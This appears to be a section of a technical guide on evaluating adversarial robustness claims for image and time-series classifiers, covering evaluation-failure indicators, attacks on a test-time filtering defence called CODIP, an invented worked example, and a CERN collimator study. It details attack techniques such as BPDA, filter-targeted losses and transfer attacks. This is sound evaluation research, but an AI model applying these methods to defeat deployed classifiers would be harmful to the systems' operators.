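| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among points extremely close to the image | Average over random draws |
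| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model it was computed on but not the real target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
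| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The transfer indicator matters most for filtering defences. Pintor and colleagues tested it on a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Three transfer attacks left accuracy between 51% and 74%, and the indicator triggered on 62% to 85% of the images. An attack that accounted for the compression reduced accuracy to 1%.

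The same indicator would trigger on at least 6.67% of the images in CODIP's first CIFAR-100 test, because the defence's accuracy was that much higher than the base classifier's on the same images. The evaluator should try an attack designed for the complete defence on the images that trigger the indicator. These images do not prove that the original attack was weak, since a defence that works also correctly classifies some images that fool the base classifier.

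None of the six indicators checks specifically whether an attack tried to make a filter discard the true class. For example, if the discarded classes have made-up scores, the surviving classes still supply a gradient, so the first indicator may not trigger. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers.

An indicator can also trigger when the measured accuracy is nearly right. Pintor and colleagues examined six recently published robust models, and the last indicator triggered for all of them, on 2 to 10 of the 10 images sampled for each. They called those evaluations unreliable, but A3 gave almost the same figures as AutoAttack for five leading RobustBench models.

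### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack has automatically checked for unsuitable models since September 2021, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Croce and colleagues explain that it notifies the user when a model breaks RobustBench's restrictions. They add that defences with an optimisation loop usually need to be tested with attacks that combine several hand-made losses.

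CODIP has such a loop, but AutoAttack cannot detect it when the evaluator attacks only the base classifier. In that case, the lack of a warning is not evidence about the complete defence.

For defences with such loops, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* recommends that evaluators who transfer images from the base classifier include altered images that failed to fool it, instead of the clean originals that AutoAttack returns in those cases. The paper also recommends Square Attack and RayS, which need no gradients, and BPDA with several approximations. One useful approximation averages the gradients at the intermediate images that the defence produces, so that the attack pushes all of them towards a wrong answer. For CODIP, an attacker could apply this to the partly transformed copies of each image.

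### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, a defence for a dataset with 100 classes uses a filter that keeps 10 of them (k = 10). On 1,000 test images, the base classifier scores 35% under AutoAttack, and the complete defence scores 46% on the images that AutoAttack produced. The developer claims a robust accuracy of 46%, a gain of 11 points.

An evaluator attacks only the filter, using the k-th-rival loss and the same limit. The true class stays in the top 10 on 420 of the 1,000 images. On the other 580, the evaluator has found a permitted change that makes the filter discard the true class. The defence's robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore at most 42%, so the claim of 46% is false for them. The evaluator has shown this without attacking or running the second stage.

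The developer was right that the defence gave 460 correct answers on AutoAttack's images, but the filter attack makes the defence misclassify at least 40 of those images. If the 35% figure for the base classifier is accurate, the defence can now add at most 7 points.

The combined result may be lower still. Suppose that AutoAttack's transferred images fool the defence on 50 of the 420 images that withstood the filter attack:

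| Measurement | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier correct under AutoAttack | 350 | 35% |
| Complete defence correct under transferred AutoAttack | 460 | 46% |
| Filter keeps the true class under the filter attack | 420 | 42% |
| Complete defence withstands both attacks | 370 | 37% |

Only 2 of the claimed 11 points remain, and an attack designed for the second stage could remove those too.

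If the claim is about a larger test set, the evaluator has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error around 42% is about 3 points either way, so the claimed 46% would still be implausible. But if the filter attack had left accuracy at 48%, it would not have refuted the claim, and the evaluator would have had to go on to the second stage.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results image by image, as in the last row, partly because separate results can be inconclusive when one defence does better than another under one attack and worse under a different one. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies this measure to three earlier test-time defences and finds that they made the base classifier less robust.

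### Checking success on the real pipeline

A study from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, shows how an attack tool's own count of successes can be misleading. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber, and a neural network helps operators align the crystals by classifying readings from two radiation monitors. Before the network receives a stretch of readings, the software rescales each monitor's signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fills unused positions with zeros.

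An attack that changes the network's input directly can create signals that the system's software would never produce, such as non-zero values in the padding. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) therefore measures robust accuracy in two ways. The tool-reported figure uses the attack software's count of successes. For the pipeline-checked figure, an attack succeeds only if the change is allowed and alters the complete system's prediction.

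They tested 296 stretches of readings with two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART. Without an attack, the network classified 93.9% correctly.

| What the attack modelled | Library | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pipeline | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| The whole pipeline | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Everything except how the change affects rescaling | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
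| Everything except the padding | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| The network's input only, with a simpler noise limit | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

In the last three rows, the tools gave robustness estimates up to 67 points lower than the pipeline check did.

Testing adversarial images on the full pipeline afterwards does not make up for an attack that ignored part of it. When the attack ignored padding, the full pipeline's accuracy on the resulting images was 91.9%, compared with 83.8% when the same library modelled the whole pipeline. The first attack spent part of its search on changes that had no effect in the full pipeline, so the 91.9% figure was at least 8.1 points too high.

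CODIP's main results also come from testing the full pipeline against an attack that didn't account for part of it, so they may be too high for the same reason.

### Fairness to the defender

An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's stated limits. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a developer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses a larger change or a different distance measure may reveal something useful but does not break the defence. The evaluator should check that the saved image, after any rounding, is still within the limit.

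The evaluator should run the same attacks on the base classifier as on the defence, with a comparable number of steps and restarts. Every image on which the filter attack succeeds also fools the base classifier, so the evaluator should count those images as failures for both. Otherwise the defence would face more attacks than the base classifier, and its gain would look too small.

The comparison should also account for the computation the defence uses. On CIFAR-100, CODIP with k = 10 added 6.67 points to the smaller network's accuracy under AutoAttack but took 123 times as long as the base classifier. The larger network, with no second stage, was 4.84 points more accurate than the smaller one. The two networks may also have been trained differently, but a developer with computation to spare would want to know how accurate a larger network alone could be.

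If a full attack on a slow defence takes too much compute, an evaluator can compute the attack on a faster version of the defence instead. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* did this for a defence that runs 20 optimisation steps per image. Adversarial images computed on the base classifier left the defence with 65.9% accuracy, an apparent gain over the base classifier's 63.0%. Images computed on a version with only 5 steps left the full defence with 61.1%. An evaluator could try the same with CODIP, using perhaps 5 of its 30 steps.

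If even that takes too long, the paper should say which parts it attacked. For the invented defence, a fair summary after the filter test would be: "The defence scored 46% on images computed against its base classifier. An attack on the filter shows that its robust accuracy is at most 42%. The second stage remains untested." Calling the defence "broken" would go too far, because it may still be better than the base classifier. Tramèr and colleagues were similarly careful in their study of thirteen defences, which aimed to assess whether the original evaluations were appropriate and did not claim that the techniques had no merit.

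### When to stop attacking

One objection to this procedure is that an adaptive attack is never finished. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. No research team can do that, and a reviewer can always ask for another loss function or another thousand steps.

Attacks alone can never prove a defence robust, but evaluators can reasonably stop when each stage has faced an attack designed for it, those attacks work on a deliberately weakened version of the defence, and doubling the computation no longer changes the result. A reviewer who wants more should then be able to name a specific weakness that the attacks did not test.

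After an adaptive attack fails, a paper can claim that the listed attacks, with the stated settings, did not reduce accuracy below the measured figure, and that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the tested images. The failed attack does not justify claiming that robust accuracy equals this figure or that the filter cannot be fooled.

Claims about improvement need more caution, because the difference between two upper bounds is not an upper bound. If the base classifier scores 35% under attack and the defence scores 42%, the true gain could be more or less than 7 points. It is probably less, since standard attacks are more reliable on an ordinary network than on a defence with several stages.

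Other teams can continue the search if the developers make it easy. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. In one re-evaluation, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. They therefore ask developers to release their code, the trained model and a simple command that runs the full defence on one image. For a filtering defence, developers could also release the filter as a separate program, so another team could attack it without running the second stage.
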